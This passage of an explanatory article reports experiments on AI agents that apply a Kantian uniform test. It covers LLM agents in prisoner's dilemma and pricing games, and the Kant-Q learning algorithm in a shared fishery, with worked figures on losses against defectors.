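The moral agents did nearly the reverse. When the prompt encouraged competition, two moral agents charged slightly less than 1.47 in many rounds. When it stressed long-run profit, they charged more than 1.47, but less than pairs of rational or untrained agents. Customers would welcome these prices, but the owners would have earned more from agents that applied the uniform test. The moral agents had learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but they didn't apply the same reasoning to prices.

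Lu and colleagues also paired a moral agent with a rational one, with three runs under each prompt. Prices were between the competitive and monopoly levels when the prompt stressed long-run profit, and stayed near the competitive level when it encouraged competition. The moral agent changed its price less often. This is a mixed encounter, but the moral agent doesn't set prices as a Kantian would, so its profits don't measure how much a Kantian's principal loses when its agent faces a Nash optimizer.

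Training methods and models change quickly, and so does the default behaviour a principal gets from an agent. Lu and colleagues gave the same games to o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI reasoning models. Without special training, these models almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma.

### An algorithm that learns only when actions match

Bharadwaj and colleagues built the uniform test into the way an agent learns. Their algorithm, Kant-Q, is a form of Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program keeps a table of estimates of how much reward will follow from each action in each situation, and it adjusts an estimate after trying the action.

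A Kant-Q agent adjusts its estimates only when all the agents took the same action. After each step, it observes its own reward and whether everyone's actions matched, but not what the others did or received. In the aquifer game, an ordinary learner would adjust its estimates after receiving 5 for defecting alone or 0 for cooperating alone. A Kant-Q agent ignores both results and learns only from the 3 it receives for mutual cooperation and the 1 it receives for mutual defection. It therefore learns what happens when everyone acts alike from experience, without having to imagine it.

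Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that this works in any symmetric game, including games where the situation changes from step to step. If the agents try every common action often enough in every situation, and adjust their estimates by ever smaller amounts, all their tables approach the same limit. Choosing the action with the highest estimate is then a simple Kantian equilibrium. If each situation has a single best common action, the agents settle on it after a finite time, but if two are equally good, they may keep choosing differently forever.

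In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the aquifer game, two Kant-Q agents learned to always cooperate, while two ordinary Q-learners learned to always defect. The agents explored independently, which was enough with two agents and two actions.

It wasn't enough in the fishery, which follows GovSim's rules. With five agents, the lake holds at most 100 tons. Each month, every agent asks for one of eight amounts between 0 and 50 tons, and whatever is left doubles, up to the limit. The lake collapses if less than one ton per agent remains. Five agents that explore independently will all try an amount that none of them currently favours only about once in a million visits, and the training lasted only a million steps.

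Bharadwaj and colleagues solve this with shared exploration. Before training, the agents agree on a starting number for their random number generators, so they all try the same random action at every step. They don't need to communicate again, and the training needed grows very slowly with the number of agents. After training, each agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The table shows the average results over 12 months.

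| Learning method | Catch per agent with 5 agents | Catch per agent with 200 agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Kant-Q, shared exploration** | 120 tons | 120 tons |
| **Kant-Q, independent exploration** | 50 tons | 20 tons |
| **Ordinary Q-learning** | 20 tons | 20 tons |
| **Q-learning on the average reward** | 113 tons | 20 tons |

The ordinary learners emptied the lake in the first month. Shared exploration is therefore essential to Kant-Q's success here, and it requires the agents to coordinate before they start. The ordinary learners didn't explore together, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the Kantian rule from the effect of shared exploration.

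The agents in the last row resemble the altruists discussed earlier, because each learns from the group's average reward. (The figures are for the exploration rate that suited them best with five agents.) In the group of five, they caught almost as much in total as Kant-Q agents, but some caught much more than others. Kant-Q agents, which learn only from their own principals' rewards, all caught the same amount.

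Bharadwaj and colleagues propose that such agents could act as proxies for large numbers of people, even when nobody knows the payoffs in advance. The people would need symmetric preferences, and all their proxies would have to run Kant-Q. Farmers who share an aquifer but have farms of unequal size probably wouldn't have symmetric preferences.

### When one of the agents defects

Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that a Kant-Q agent neither detects nor punishes a defector, and they didn't test it against one. No experiment described here pits an agent that applies the uniform test against a committed defector and compares what the agent's principal earned with what a best response would have earned. But Kant-Q's rules are simple enough that we can work out what would happen against one.

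The first example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a reward counts for 10% less with each round of delay. After training with its own kind, a Kant-Q agent estimates that cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 28. If it then meets an agent that always defects, it cooperates and gets 0, but it doesn't change its estimates because the actions don't match. If it tries defecting, the actions match and it gets 1, but its estimate for defecting stays at 28 because it still expects mutual cooperation from then on. So it keeps cooperating, and A gets 0 in every round except when the agent experiments.

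An agent that had trained with the defector from the beginning would instead learn to defect, and A would get 1. In the experiments, all estimates started between 0 and 1. The estimate for defecting would soon rise above 1, while the estimate for cooperating would never change. This protection is accidental, because the agent would have kept cooperating if its estimate for cooperating had started high enough.

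In the fishery, the loss depends on the kind of defector. Suppose four trained Kant-Q agents, one of which is A's, share the lake with a fifth agent. The four Kant-Q agents each take 10 tons when the lake holds 100 or 90 tons, 5 when it holds 80, and nothing when it holds 20. The figures below follow from this policy and the rules of the fishery.

| What the fifth agent does | A receives over 12 months | The fifth principal receives |
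|---|---|---|
| **Runs Kant-Q** | 120 tons | 120 tons |
| **Takes 15, 10 and 10 tons in turn** | 100 tons | 140 tons |
| **Asks for 50 tons every month** | 10 tons | 70 tons |

The patient free rider takes a little too much in the first month of every three, and the Kant-Q agents respond to the smaller stock by taking less in the third. A loses 20 tons but still gets five times as much as she would have if everyone had emptied the lake at once. The greedy defector leaves only 20 tons after the first month and takes them all in the second. A gets 10 tons, half what she would have got if all five agents had overfished from the start. If her agent had foreseen this and also asked for 50 tons in the first month, she would have got about 35.

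Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest giving Kant-Q a test for whether the other agents are Kantian, and having it play a best response when they aren't. Such a test would have time to work against the patient free rider, but it would have to detect the greedy defector before the first catch. If all four Kant-Q agents recognized the defector only afterwards and tried to take what was left, they would get about 4 tons each, and A would end the year with 14.
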